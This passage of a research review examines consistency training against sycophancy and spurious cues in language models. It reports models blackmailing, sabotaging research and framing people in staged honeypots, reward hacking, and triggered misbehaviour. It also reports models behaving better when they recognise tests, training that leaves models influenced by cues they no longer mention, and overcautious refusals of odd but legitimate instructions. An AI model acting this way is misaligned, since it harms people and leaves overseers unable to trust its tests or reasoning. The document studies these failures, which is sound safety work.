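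The drop of 16 points is also surprisingly large compared with the effect on the trained pressure. Averaged over seven models, the share of responses that kept their position against claims of authority rose from 96.1% to 97.2% on factual questions and from 94.2% to 96.6% on matters of opinion. The measures differ, but a model that already ignored nearly all claims of authority can't have learned much more resistance to them. Other effects of the training, such as firmer answers, might explain the improvement on wrong suggestions. Mohsin and colleagues didn't include a model with only the initial fine-tuning in this test, though it would have been a useful control.

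One part of the reward may also have encouraged models to disagree with the user, because it penalises agreement even when the evidence supports the user's opinion. After training, Llama 3.1 was slightly less positive about text that the user claimed to have written than about other text. It is also unclear how much better the models became at following evidence, because the paper defines its measures of this in two incompatible ways.

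Mohsin and colleagues also wrote 200 prompts in which the pressure is part of a story. The user might mention what a professor said, what everyone in a research group believes, or how many years they have spent defending a view. Training made Llama 3.1 more consistent in five of the six combinations of pressure and question type. In the sixth, emotional investment in matters of opinion, the share of consistent answers fell from 93.4% to 93.1%. If the prompts were evenly divided, each combination had only about 33, so most of these differences amount to one prompt or less. They are weak evidence that the training transfers to stories about authority or that it fails on emotional appeals.

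The paper's conclusion mentions improvements of 11 to 18 points on two parts of ELEPHANT, a test of social sycophancy, but no improvement on the parts where the model has to challenge the user's premise or moral position. *FIGS* (2026), which introduces another sycophancy test, points out that ELEPHANT counts acknowledging a user's feelings as sycophancy, so a model could improve its score just by becoming colder. *FIGS* avoids this by scoring unwarranted agreement separately from empathy.

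### When the user keeps going

None of these tests lasts longer than a couple of turns. A small weakness can matter much more in a long conversation. If a model had a 3% chance of giving in at each turn, independently of earlier turns, it would give in at some point during 25 turns with a probability of

1 − 0.97²⁵ ≈ 53%.

Training that halved the chance per turn would lower this only to about 31%.

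*Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) tests five models that handle both images and text, and measures sycophancy in their written reasoning. The average rate for Grok 4.2 Reasoning was 37.1% with a single message and 10.9% over several turns. The rates for Mistral Small 4 were closer, at 61.4% and 56.7%. An appeal to authority had more effect than social pressure in a single message, but social pressure had more effect when the user kept it up. A developer who ranked pressures by their effect in one message could therefore train against the wrong ones for longer conversations.

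*SPINE* (2026) uses a simulated user who adapts to the model's replies and argues for up to 25 turns. Models held their position better on topics that harmlessness training covers, such as stereotypes, than on ordinary factual claims. *SPINE* attributes this to developers training models to refuse to endorse stereotypes, but not training them in the same way to defend a correct fact against someone who persists. It infers this from the pattern of results and doesn't compare models with and without such training. If this explanation is right, training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't automatically make it defend facts under persistent pressure.

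Researchers can also train models directly on long arguments. *Sycophancy under Pressure* (2025) starts with science questions that the model is assumed to have answered correctly, then adds a user who disagrees and proposes a randomly chosen wrong option. It trains the model to reason its way back to the correct answer. Unlike consistency training, this requires labels. Because the user is always wrong, a model could fit the data by never changing its answer.

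No published experiment seems to have trained a model on a listed cue, such as a user's guess, and then measured whether it keeps its correct answers through a long argument. Mohsin and colleagues leave longer conversations to future work. In the closest experiment, Gautam and colleagues had a user reject a model's answers for 20 turns, but they measured distress instead of accuracy. When they let Gemma issue a command to delete itself, it never did so in control conversations, where the user didn't reject its answers. Training on the rejections with ACT, AttCT or MLPCT left self-deletion at least as common as before, so even direct training on a long conversation can fail with the wrong method.

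### Training on scenarios like the test

The most informative experiments on pressures to deceive are in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). They use *honeypots*, staged scenarios that give a model a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. In the three main ones, the model can blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, misbehaved in 22% of its runs.

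Kutasov and colleagues first generated thousands of scenarios very similar to the test, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model behaved well, and fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on them. The rate of misbehaviour fell only to 15%.

They then generated new responses with extra guidance in the model's instructions, such as to be open about uncertainty, avoid deception and leave final decisions to people. They removed this guidance before training. The new responses more often discussed the ethics of the situation instead of just passing up the chance to misbehave.

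| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Size (millions of tokens) | Misbehaviour in honeypots (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22 |
| Honeypots, good behaviour only | 30 | 15 |
| Honeypots, with the best extra guidance | About 30 | About 3 |
| The same, with more examples | About 85 | About 1 |
| Ethical advice to users | 3 | 0 to 1 |

This approach provides a training target when there is no clean prompt. The developer gets a better response by adding something to the prompt, whereas in BCT they remove something. Developers can also add to the prompt in OPCT when a model knows a safety fact but doesn't mention it. Kutasov and colleagues also tried a variant closer to BCT, putting an instruction to "stop at nothing" before well-behaved responses during training. They report that this variant reduced misbehaviour more.

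However, the honeypot training did not reduce misbehaviour in the automated alignment assessment, a separate audit covering a much wider range of situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that Anthropic trained on synthetic honeypots, shows a similar pattern. Its blackmail rate was close to zero, but in situations unlike its training data it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. These two models differ in many other ways, so the experiment with Sonnet 4 is better evidence.

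Kutasov and colleagues conclude that training on the test can be risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much less common overall.

### Training on advice and reasons

In each conversation in the best dataset, a user who could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or avoiding oversight asks for advice, and Claude helps them think it through. The dataset contained no honeypots, in which Claude itself faces the dilemma and has to act by using tools.

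Sonnet 4 did about as well on the honeypots after training on 3 million tokens of these conversations as it did after training on 85 million tokens of honeypot data. Training on the conversations also gave it the best overall score for misbehaviour in the automated assessment. The data that looked less like the test therefore worked better both on the test and outside it.

Most of the transfer evidently came from the quality of the responses rather than the subject of the conversations. In the last step of producing the dataset, Claude reread each conversation alongside the relevant part of its *constitution*, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why, and rewrote the response to fit. Without this step, the trained model still misbehaved in 19% of the honeypots, hardly better than with no training.

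Kutasov and colleagues believe the responses worked because they teach the reasons for good behaviour. That is plausible, but rewriting a response can change much besides its reasons, including its tone and level of detail, and the experiments don't separate the effects of these changes.

Training on other kinds of text also affected behavior in new situations. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about AIs that behave well, most of which had nothing to do with blackmail. In the best case, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The benefit of such documents also lasted through later reinforcement learning. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on text about their intended values before ordinary alignment training. Two models given identical alignment training could end up with different values,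 depending on the earlier text. This makes it hard to predict transfer from the alignment training examples alone.

More conventional training can also transfer if someone searches hard enough for a good method. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to reduce ten known problems, including deception, sycophancy and jailbreaks. Each agent proposed a training method, trained a model for about half an hour, measured the result and tried again. According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the model's starting score on deception and a perfect score, while human researchers closed 20%.

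The best methods also worked on a held-out benchmark and in simulated multi-turn conversations. These results are more relevant than those on the benchmarks the agents had optimised for, and more encouraging than the honeypot result. But researchers already knew how to measure each problem, so the study doesn't show what would happen with a problem nobody had identified.

Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), written from inside Anthropic, is more pessimistic. Lindsey writes that alignment training often fails to generalise well, and that attempts to shape Claude's character may affect only a narrow set of contexts. This is an overall judgement of Anthropic's experience, not the result of one experiment. Lindsey also mentions recent incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed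 to take.

### Good behaviour in some contexts only

A model's good behaviour can depend on context. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) showed that models trained to misbehave in response to a trigger could keep doing so after standard safety training. In later cases, models misbehaved only in some contexts even though nobody had planted a trigger.

Nearly all of Claude 4's training for harmless behaviour consisted of conversations without tools. Kutasov and colleagues think this is the main reason it misbehaved when acting as an agent. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) similarly found that safety training on chat-like prompts made their model behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved in agentic tasks.

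In a test where Claude Sonnet 4 could sabotage cancer research, it did so more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. A name shouldn't affect whether a model sabotages research, so it is a spurious cue, like a user's guess.

Kutasov and colleagues reduced the dependence on context by varying the training prompts. They added more varied instructions and descriptions of tools the model never needed to ordinary conversations with harmful requests, leaving the users' requests unchanged. Misbehaviour in honeypots then fell faster during training. The improvement was small, but the edits were simple.

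Misbehaviour can also become context-dependent as a side effect of a safety method. Fine-tuning a model on narrow harmful data, such as bad medical advice, can make it misbehave on unrelated questions. *Inoculation prompting* is meant to prevent this by explicitly asking for the bad behaviour in the training prompts. The model then tends to behave well when that request is removed, but restoring it brings the misbehaviour back. Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that similar prompts can do so too.

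Gautam and colleagues used BCT to fix this. They had fine-tuned three open models on reckless advice about extreme sports, and inoculated each one. When the inoculation instruction was restored, the models misbehaved in 29 to 40% of their responses. Gautam and colleagues then trained each model for one pass with BCT, using as targets about 200 responses that the same model had given without the instruction.

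Misbehaviour with the instruction fell to nearly zero. Fine-tuning the models on 200 ordinary instructions instead reduced it much less, so further training alone doesn't explain the result. The outcome was similar for models trained on bad medical or financial advice.

The repair also worked on prompts absent from the BCT data, including paraphrases of the instruction and indirect versions, such as asking the model to speak as a sports professional and skip the disclaimers. Averaged over the three models, misbehaviour was at most 4% on nearly all of the 17 prompts. The main exception was "You are a malicious, evil assistant", which still produced misbehaviour 11 to 17% of the time, compared with 60% for the original models, which had received no harmful training.

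This is good evidence that BCT can reach unlisted versions of a trigger, including some that don't mention the trained behaviour. But each model gave only 40 responses per prompt, so the true rate could be several per cent even where the score is zero. The model also already behaved well without the instruction, so BCT could train it to copy a good response. Finally, the model may have learned to ignore instructions more generally, which would look the same as a successful repair in a test that counts only misbehaviour.

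### Signs of a test as a spurious cue

Some models behave better when they recognise that they are in a test. For these models, signs of a test are a spurious cue, because a model should behave the same whether or not anyone is evaluating it. This cue also undermines the honeypot experiments because it affects their measurements.

Suppose a model recognises a share a of the tests. If it misbehaves at rate m₁ in those and at rate m₂ in the rest, researchers will measure

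a·m₁ + (1 − a)·m₂.

Suppose a model never misbehaves in tests it recognises and misbehaves in 10% of the tests it doesn't. If it recognises 80% of tests, the measured rate of misbehaviour is 2%. If training raises recognition to 98%, the measured rate falls to 0.2%, although the model still misbehaves just as often when it doesn't suspect a test.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5's measured rate of misalignment fell to 0% on Anthropic's existing tests. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk, attributes the score to the model realising that it was being tested. In response, Anthropic's researchers altered the model's activations during the audit to make it less aware that it was being tested.

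Sonnet 4.5 was also one of the two released models that Anthropic had trained on synthetic honeypots. The training may have taught it to recognise honeypots, much as a model can learn to detect a biasing cue instead of becoming insensitive to it. Nobody has shown that this happened. In the experiments by Kutasov and colleagues, the models' pretraining ended before Anthropic published the original blackmail scenario, so the models can't have read about it, but they could still have noticed that a scenario looked staged.

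A model can believe it is being tested without saying so, so reading its responses isn't enough to rule this out. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained a system to translate a model's activations into ordinary language. It helped them find such cases in an audit of Claude Opus 4.6.

Developers have tried to make tests more realistic, but this gets harder as models detect subtler signs of testing. Imran and colleagues instead propose consistency training, which would teach a model to behave the same way whether or not it detects such signs.

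RMCT suits this purpose better than BCT, because BCT needs a clean prompt and developers can't remove every sign of a test. They can vary how test-like a prompt looks, for instance by paraphrasing it or changing the available tools, and then train the model to show a given behaviour at the same rate across the versions. Imran and colleagues suggest using the most deployment-like prompts as the reference. If a model misbehaved in 2% of test-like prompts and 10% of deployment-like ones, training would aim to *raise* the 2% to 10%. The model would score worse on the tests, but the tests would show how it behaves in deployment, and ordinary safety training could then reduce the misbehaviour.

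No experiment yet supports this argument. Imran and colleagues have tested RMCT only on biasing cues in multiple-choice questions. The proposal also depends on having some prompts that the model takes for real use. A model that is good at recognising tests might identify every prompt as a test, and training would then only make it consistent across different kinds of test.

Imran and colleagues raise the related worry that a model might learn to recognise when it is being trained or tested for consistency, and be consistent only then. Developers would see the same behaviour in every version of their tests and wrongly conclude that it extends to real use. They argue that this is especially likely if whatever originally taught the model to treat tests differently is still part of its training, because being consistent only during checks would satisfy both that part of the training and the consistency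 training.

For now, they recommend against adding consistency training to the standard process for deployed models. They suggest applying it to a separate copy and comparing that copy with the original. If the two behave very differently on a test, the original may have been responding to signs of being tested. The difference could also be a side effect of the extra training, so it would be a reason to investigate rather than proof that the original had noticed the test.

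## When does consistency training make a model worse or harder to monitor?

Consistency training can make a model worse or harder to monitor if the model behaves badly on the clean prompt, if copying its clean behaviour stops it from mentioning a cue that still influences it, or if the cue contained information it should have used. The evidence for the first problem comes from models that researchers had deliberately made worse, while the other two have appeared in ordinary models.

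### Starting from a bad model

In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani report more than 600 training runs on 108 misbehaving models. They made these by fine-tuning seven open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, to misbehave in one of four ways:

- *Reward hacking:* the model cheats on tasks, for example by writing code that only handles the known test cases.
- *Emergent misalignment:* the model learns to give risky financial advice, then gives harmful answers to unrelated questions as well.
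- *Spurious correlation:* the model rates restaurant reviews as positive if they mention the ambiance.
- *Sycophancy:* the model confirms a user's wrong answer to a simple arithmetic problem. It learned this from about 20 examples in which the user's answer was right.

They then applied seven kinds of consistency training and measured the misbehaviour again. The table shows the results for ACT and BCT, with 20 runs for each combination.

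| Misbehaviour | Change after ACT (points) | Runs that improved | Change after BCT (points) | Runs that improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −55.2 | 20 | −48.5 | 19 |
| Emergent misalignment | −17.2 | 19 | −17.5 | 19 |
| Spurious correlation | +9.5 | 6 | −13.2 | 14 |
| Sycophancy | +18.8 | 2 | +10.0 | 7 |

The increase in sycophancy after BCT isn't statistically significant, but the one after ACT is.

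The large improvements are less impressive than they look, because the training seems to have badly damaged the models. On MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, they averaged 28% after ACT and 26% after BCT, compared with about 52% after the other five methods. A breakdown by base model in the same appendix doesn't fit these averages, so the extent of the damage is uncertain. A model that can barely answer questions is also unable to do much reward hacking. Damage could also have distorted the sycophancy results, since the grader had to mark every reply as either agreeing with or correcting the user, with no option for nonsense.

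Irpan and colleagues had found that the same two methods reduce sycophancy. Africa and Mani attribute the difference to the starting models. Irpan and colleagues used ordinary models, which mostly gave sound answers to clean prompts, so the training spread good behaviour. The deliberately sycophantic models often gave sycophantic answers even to clean prompts, so the training target was sycophantic too.

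That explanation is sensible, but it doesn't quite fit the paper's example of a clean prompt, which asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21 and contains no guess for the model to agree with. The target could be sycophantic only if the earlier fine-tuning had made the model confirm and praise things whatever the prompt contained.

The increase also nearly disappeared in a model that already had ordinary assistant training. Averaged over the other five methods, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and fell by 0.2 points in the Instruct version. The danger therefore seems greatest when a developer applies consistency training before ordinary alignment training. In either case, Africa and Mani recommend testing for new problems after consistency training.

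### Does selecting answers amplify the bad ones?

The other five methods train the model on its own answers, and some of them choose each answer from several candidates. With *self-confidence*, for example, the model writes three answers to each prompt and trains on the one it gave the highest average probability per token.

Africa and Mani prove a result about when such a choice makes things worse. Let η(s) be the probability that an answer with score s is a case of misbehaviour. If the method picks the highest-scoring of k independent answers, the rate of misbehaviour among the chosen answers is

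average of η(highest of the k scores).

Selection therefore increases misbehaviour if η rises with the score, reduces it if η falls, and has no effect if η is flat.

Suppose half of a model's answers get a high score and half a low one, and that 60% of the high-scoring answers are sycophantic, compared with 20% of the low-scoring ones. Without selection, 40% of the training answers are sycophantic. With three candidates, at least one has a high score 7/8 of the time, so the rate rises to

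7/8 × 60% + 1/8 × 20% = 55%.

If the two rates were the other way round, selection would lower it from 40% to 25%.

In the actual data, η was nearly flat for most combinations of method and misbehaviour. In one typical case, reward hacking ranged only from 47% to 56% across ten groups of answers sorted by score. Selection can't have a large effect when the curve is this flat. Training on a single unselected answer reduced reward hacking about as much as training on answers chosen from up to 16 candidates. For one method, the reduction was largest with one candidate and disappeared with eight.

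Africa and Mani conclude that the main cause is a shift in the training distribution, meaning that the training answers as a whole differ from what the model would normally write, so fine-tuning on them changes the model even without any selection. In their tests, replacing some of the answers with ones from the original 8B model reduced reward hacking further, while replacing them with ones from a stronger 70B model made the reduction smaller. But they didn't vary the size of the shift directly, so this explanation is provisional.

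They also trained models on the single most likely answer to each prompt, with no selection or revision. The table compares this with the five methods, in percentage points. Negative numbers are improvements.

| Training answers | Reward hacking | Emergent misalignment | Spurious correlation | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely answer, no selection | −7.1 | −0.8 | +1.2 | −0.7 |
| Most confident of three | −2.8 | 0.0 | +2.2 | +4.2 |
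| Best of three, picked by a separate model | −27.7 | +0.2 | −3.9 | −1.7 |
| Kept only if the same in another format | −2.0 | −1.4 | +2.5 | +4.2 |
| Revised by the model | −11.6 | −5.3 | +0.1 | +7.8 |
| Labelled with the model's own score | −1.5 | −1.9 | −2.7 | +6.0 |

For reward hacking, plain self-training did better than three of the five methods, which supports the idea of a distribution shift. Sycophancy, however, hardly changed after plain self-training but rose with four of the five methods, so selecting or revising the answers may itself increase sycophancy. The evidence for this is weak, because only one of the differences from plain self-training was statistically significant and most of the methods also sampled their answers more randomly.

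Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training strengthens stable behaviour and suppresses brittle behaviour. The sycophantic answers followed a fixed template of validation and praise, while the reward hacks varied a lot. But in ten runs on the two 70B models, reward hacking never fell, and it rose by 23 points on average. Perhaps larger models cheat in more consistent ways. If so, a behaviour that is brittle in a small model may be stable in a large one, and developers would have to repeat the tests at the size they plan to release.

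### Influence without a mention

People who monitor a model by reading its reasoning need that reasoning to mention what influenced the answer. Imran and colleagues tested whether consistency training makes such mentions rarer. On questions where adding a cue switched the model's answer to the cued option, they counted the responses that contained any text that wouldn't make sense without the cue. The cue probably influenced these answers, so a response that doesn't mention it leaves out information the reader needs.

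After BCT on wrong arguments, both Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b mentioned the trained cue much less often and the held-out cues less often on average. Control models trained on clean prompts mentioned cues at close to the original rate, so ordinary fine-tuning doesn't explain the drop. BCT made gpt-oss-20b less likely to mention held-out cues without significantly reducing their average influence on the model.

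This happens because BCT trains on whole responses. Suppose the user suggests B in the planet question, and consider two correct responses:

- "You suggested Mars, but Mercury has the smallest orbit, so the answer is C."
- "Mercury has the smallest orbit, so the answer is C."

Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) takes its target responses from clean prompts, so the targets don't mention the cue. Training on them makes the model less likely to mention the cue and reject it, although such a response is just as correct and more informative. Every example teaches the model both to give the answer it would give without the cue and to leave the cue out of its response. A model can learn to leave the cue out while still being influenced by it. If a user's guess still sways the model on some question, it will then argue for that answer without mentioning the guess.

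RMCT avoids most of this pressure, since the two responses above would get the same reward. Imran and colleagues found no significant drop in mentions of any held-out cue after RMCT on wrong arguments. On average, gpt-oss-20b mentioned the held-out cues more often, but it mentioned the wrong arguments used in training less often. When the training also included incorrectly solved examples, RMCT again reduced mentions, though much less than BCT did.

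RMCT can still discourage a model from mentioning the cue if responses that follow the cue mention it more often than other responses do. In the earlier example, a response that chose B earned −0.21 and any other response earned +0.14, with 40% of responses choosing B. Suppose 80% of the responses that choose B mention the argument, compared with 30% of the others. Responses that mention it would then earn −0.084 on average, and responses that don't would earn +0.084. Training would therefore discourage mentioning the argument, even though the reward doesn't depend directly on whether a response mentions it. Imran and colleagues propose adding a separate reward for mentioning the cue, but they didn't test it.

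### How much monitoring is lost?

Monitors may lose less than the measured drop suggests. Imran and colleagues knew which cue to look for and counted even indirect references to it. A monitor who didn't know the cue might have missed many of these references before training, and so would lose little when they disappeared.

Chua and colleagues used a stricter standard when they read 1,040 biased responses from GPT-3.5 and its fine-tuned versions. They didn't count a response as admitting an argument's influence if it discussed the argument but claimed to judge it objectively. By this standard, the original model almost never admitted that a cue had influenced it. It admitted the influence of the user's guess in 4% of 84 responses, and the BCT model did so in none of 42. Training could hardly reduce such rare admissions, but models that write longer reasoning may make them more often and so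 have more to lose.

Training also changes the set of questions on which the model switches its answer. As the model becomes less sensitive to a cue, random variation causes a larger share of the remaining switches, and the model has less reason to mention a cue that didn't influence it. Suppose it mentions the cue in 60% of the switches the cue caused and in 20% of the random ones. If the cue caused 26 of 42 switches before training and 8 of 24 afterwards, the measured rate of mentioning the cue would fall from 45% to 33% without the model becoming any less candid.

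This probably isn't the whole explanation, though. On Llama, BCT and RMCT reduced the influence of held-out cues by about the same amount, but only BCT significantly reduced how often the model mentioned them.

Imran and colleagues worry most about uses where people rely on the model's reasoning as a warning, such as detecting that a model has noticed it is being tested. Another such use is detecting *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that the model reads. A model trained to act as if the hidden text were absent might also fail to tell the user about it.

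### Ignoring what the user asked for

A model can also become too resistant to cues. Chua and colleagues tested whether training a model to ignore users' guesses would also make it ignore instructions that look like mistakes. They used three tasks in which the model has to follow unexpected instructions. In *Memo Trap*, it has to end a famous phrase with an unusual word. In *Redefine*, the user gives a familiar symbol a new meaning. In *Resisting Correction*, it has to repeat a text exactly, including its errors.

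| Task | GPT-3.5 (%) | Self-training control (%) | BCT, half of the data (%) | BCT, 2% of the data (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memo Trap | 71.3 | 63.9 | 56.8 | 60.1 |
| Redefine | 54.4 | 55.3 | 49.8 | 54.0 |
| Resisting Correction | 31.4 | 29.3 | 28.4 | 35.5 |
| All three | 52.4 | 49.5 | 45.0 | 49.9 |

Overall accuracy fell from 52.4% to 45.0% after BCT. Fine-tuning alone accounts for 2.9 points of this drop, and the wrapped prompts account for the other 4.5. The model's score on MT-Bench, a test of ordinary instructions, didn't fall, so the problem seems limited to instructions that look wrong. Chua and colleagues suggest that the model learned to ignore misleading statements and overgeneralised to instructions that look misleading. The extra refusals after BCT on jailbreaks may have a similar cause.

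In the last column, where BCT examples made up only 2% of a larger dataset, accuracy was about the same as in the control, and the model still kept nearly all of the transfer to held-out cues. Mixing in many ordinary instructions may therefore prevent most of this side effect.

### When a user's opinion is evidence

Ignoring a cue is right only if the cue carries no information about the answer. Users' opinions often do. Suppose a model is unsure about a question and, on the clean prompt, gives B a probability of 30%, C 50%, and A and D 20% between them. The user then says "I think the answer is B". By Bayes' rule, the new probability of each answer is proportional to

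(its probability before) × (how likely the user would be to say B if it were correct).

Assume that a user who is wrong picks each wrong option equally often, and doesn't tend to make the same mistakes as the model.

| How often such users are right (%) | B (%) | C (%) | A or D (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 30 | 50 | 20 |
| 50 | 56 | 31 | 13 |
| 80 | 84 | 12 | 5 |

If users are right 25% of the time, they are guessing, and the model should ignore their suggestion of B. If they are right more than about 36% of the time, B becomes the best answer. If they are right 80% of the time, an invariant model would still answer C and would be right in only 12% of such cases.

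BCT's standard training data hides this problem, because the suggested answers in it are random. Real users don't choose their opinions at random.

*BASIL* (2025) uses Bayes' rule to measure sycophancy. It treats the user's belief as evidence and tests whether the model's probabilities become less rational after the user states it, instead of counting every change as a fault.

### Correct hints lose their influence too

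Gupta and colleagues tested whether models can still use a correct hint after consistency training. They took questions that a model got wrong without a cue, then suggested either the correct answer or a different wrong one. Before training, the models followed each kind of hint on more than half of the questions. After training with BCT, ACT, AttCT or RMCT, they followed both kinds far less often. The drop was about as large for correct hints as for wrong ones, ranging from 2 points smaller to 7 points larger.

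All of these methods reach their lowest training loss when the model ignores the cue, so some drop in performance was to be expected. BCT also trained the models directly against correct hints. The user's suggestion was right in 239 of the training questions, and Gemma had answered 144 of those incorrectly without the suggestion. On these 144 questions, BCT trained Gemma to repeat its wrong answer even though the prompt contained the right one.

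Gupta and colleagues tried shifting BCT's target answers towards the suggestion, as if the user were right 80% of the time, and separately tried using the correct labels to fix or drop bad targets. Both versions preserved more of the influence of correct hints but left the models more vulnerable to wrong ones. Putting the training cues in four positions made the training also work for cues at the end of the prompt, but on Llama it reduced the influence of correct hints more than any other BCT variant.

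It may be unreasonable to expect the models to do much better on these prompts. They didn't know the answers, and "I think the answer is B" looks the same whether B is right or wrong. To use the hint well, a model needs partial knowledge of the subject or information about how reliable the user is.

### Evidence and pressure

When a prompt does contain such information, models use it. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, added false claims to questions that four commercial models had answered correctly. The models followed a claim more often when it came from an apparently credible source than from the user, and more often as the source's stated accuracy rose. Telling a model that only a factual grader, not the user, would see its answer made little difference. These results suggest that the models were partly treating the user's claim as evidence,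 not only trying to please.

Models that resist users' suggestions more also tend to resist good sources more. In a test where half of the suggestions were correct, Shapira and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. When the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, the rates were 27% and 98%. Opus 5 looks better if only users' suggestions are tested, but it also ignored most suggestions from the trustworthy source. Instructions meant to reduce sycophancy also lowered both rates within the same model.

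Training a model to resist unsupported objections can also make it less likely to correct its own mistakes. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, trained four open models to keep correct answers when a user objects without giving a reason. They used preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse responses, and then tested whether the models would still correct wrong answers after reading relevant evidence. On a fact-checking dataset, the rate at which Llama 3.1 8B gave in to bare objections fell by 33 points, but the rate at which it corrected itself fell by 49 to 54 points. On questions about little-known people and works, the same kind of training improved both resistance to objections and self-correction. Training on both goals together helped, but it didn't improve both in 7 of the 16 combinations of model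 and dataset.

Many tests of overcorrection are less clear because the user gives the correct answer without evidence. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) reports that models fine-tuned against sycophancy accepted only 27% to 47% of such corrections. But the user also said "I am not sure", and a model that accepted every suggestion would get a perfect score. Shapira and colleagues argue for judging a change of answer by the support available at the time, not by whether the new answer is right. By that standard, rejecting an unsupported correction can be reasonable even when the user is right.

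*Room to Reconsider* (2026) finds that an uninformative challenge can help a model correct its own mistakes when it has room to reason before answering. If a model's first answer was hasty, training it to repeat that answer when asked "Are you sure?" would remove a chance to fix it. This is true even though the question seems like an ideal cue to ignore, since it gives no evidence about which answer is right.

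## Can a model be trained and tested against cues that nobody has listed?

A model can be trained and tested against unlisted cues to some extent. Several methods train a model without a list of spurious cues, but each replaces the list with another assumption, such as a list of the features that should matter. Tests on held-out cues can put an upper bound on how often the model fails on new ones, but a useful bound requires dozens of cues, and it doesn't apply to an attacker who picks the cue.

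### Two explanations for the same data

IRM needs data that someone has divided into environments. Without that division or some other extra information, the data can't show which features are spurious, as Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, prove. Their example is a version of Colored MNIST in which each image has a shape and a colour:

| Shape matches the label | Colour matches the label | Share of images (%) |
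|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 63.75 |
| Yes | No | 11.25 |
| No | Yes | 21.25 |
| No | No | 3.75 |

Overall, the shape matches the label in 75% of images and the colour in 85%. At least two processes could have produced this table:

- Shape is the invariant feature and matches 75% of the time everywhere. Colour matches 80% of the time in one half of the data and 90% in the other.
- Colour is the invariant feature and matches 85% of the time everywhere. Shape matches 80% of the time in one half and 70% in the other.

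Someone who sees only the pooled images and labels gets the same table in both cases, so any rule for choosing a feature will choose the wrong one in at least one case, however much data there is. If the two halves stay separate, IRM can tell the cases apart. Lin and colleagues prove that other data of this kind also has an alternative explanation with different invariant features.

### Guessing the environments

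Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, nevertheless got good results without environment labels. Their method, EIIL, has three steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier, called the reference model.
2. Split the training examples into two groups so that the relation between the reference model's output and the label differs as much as possible between them.
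3. Treat the groups as environments and run IRM or a similar method on them.

On standard Colored MNIST, EIIL scored 68.4% in the test environment, compared with 65.5% for IRM with the original environments and 13.8% for ERM.

This works if the reference model relies on the spurious feature. In the table above, colour predicts the label better than shape does, so the reference model will mostly use colour. The second step puts the images whose colour matches the label in one group and the rest in the other. Shape matches the label 75% of the time in both groups (63.75/85 and 11.25/15), so it looks invariant, and IRM keeps it.

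But one could also split the images by whether their *shape* matches the label. Colour would then match the label 85% of the time in both groups, and so look invariant instead. Nothing in the data makes one split better than the other, so the choice depends entirely on what the reference model happened to learn.

Lin and colleagues tested EIIL on both versions of the problem. The table shows accuracy in the test environment.

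| Method | Shape is invariant (%) | Colour is invariant (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| EIIL | 67.2 | 17.8 |
| IRM with the true environments | 66.4 | 84.7 |

EIIL discarded colour when colour was the feature to keep, and it did far worse than ordinary training. Creager and colleagues found the same weakness when they reduced the label noise. Shape then predicted the label better than colour did, so the reference model learned shape, and EIIL failed.

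The assumption is often reasonable. In a set of bird pictures where the background usually matches the species, EIIL raised accuracy on the worst group from 60.3% to 78.7%, compared with 84.6% for a method that was given the groups. EIIL worked better with a reference model that hadn't finished training. Creager and colleagues suspect this is because networks learn easy features, such as background colour, first.

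Lin and colleagues instead propose learning the split from side information that often comes with the data, such as the time or place of each example. This works only if the side information reveals enough about how the spurious features vary.

Training data for language models can be similarly ambiguous. If users' opinions in a training set usually agree with the correct answers, a model can fit the data either by reading the question or by copying the user. In consistency training, the developer resolves this ambiguity by specifying that the user's opinion shouldn't affect the answer.

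### Perturbing activations instead of prompts

*Latent adversarial training* (LAT) doesn't require anyone to write a cue. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, divide a network into a first part, f, which turns the input into activations, and a second part, g, which turns the activations into an output. They then solve

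minimise Σ [ max loss(g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), yᵢ) over all δᵢ with ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε ].

For each example, an optimiser searches for the small change δᵢ to the network's activations that most harms its output. Training then adjusts the network to give the right output despite this change. The hope is that a harmful prompt nobody has thought of would act through internal features that such changes can also alter.

In the earlier linear model, where the output is v·x, training on a listed cue u reduces v·u. LAT instead trains against the worst change of length ε, which shifts the output by ε‖v‖, so it reduces the model's sensitivity in every direction. This includes the directions of genuine features, which keep their influence only because they are needed to predict the labels.

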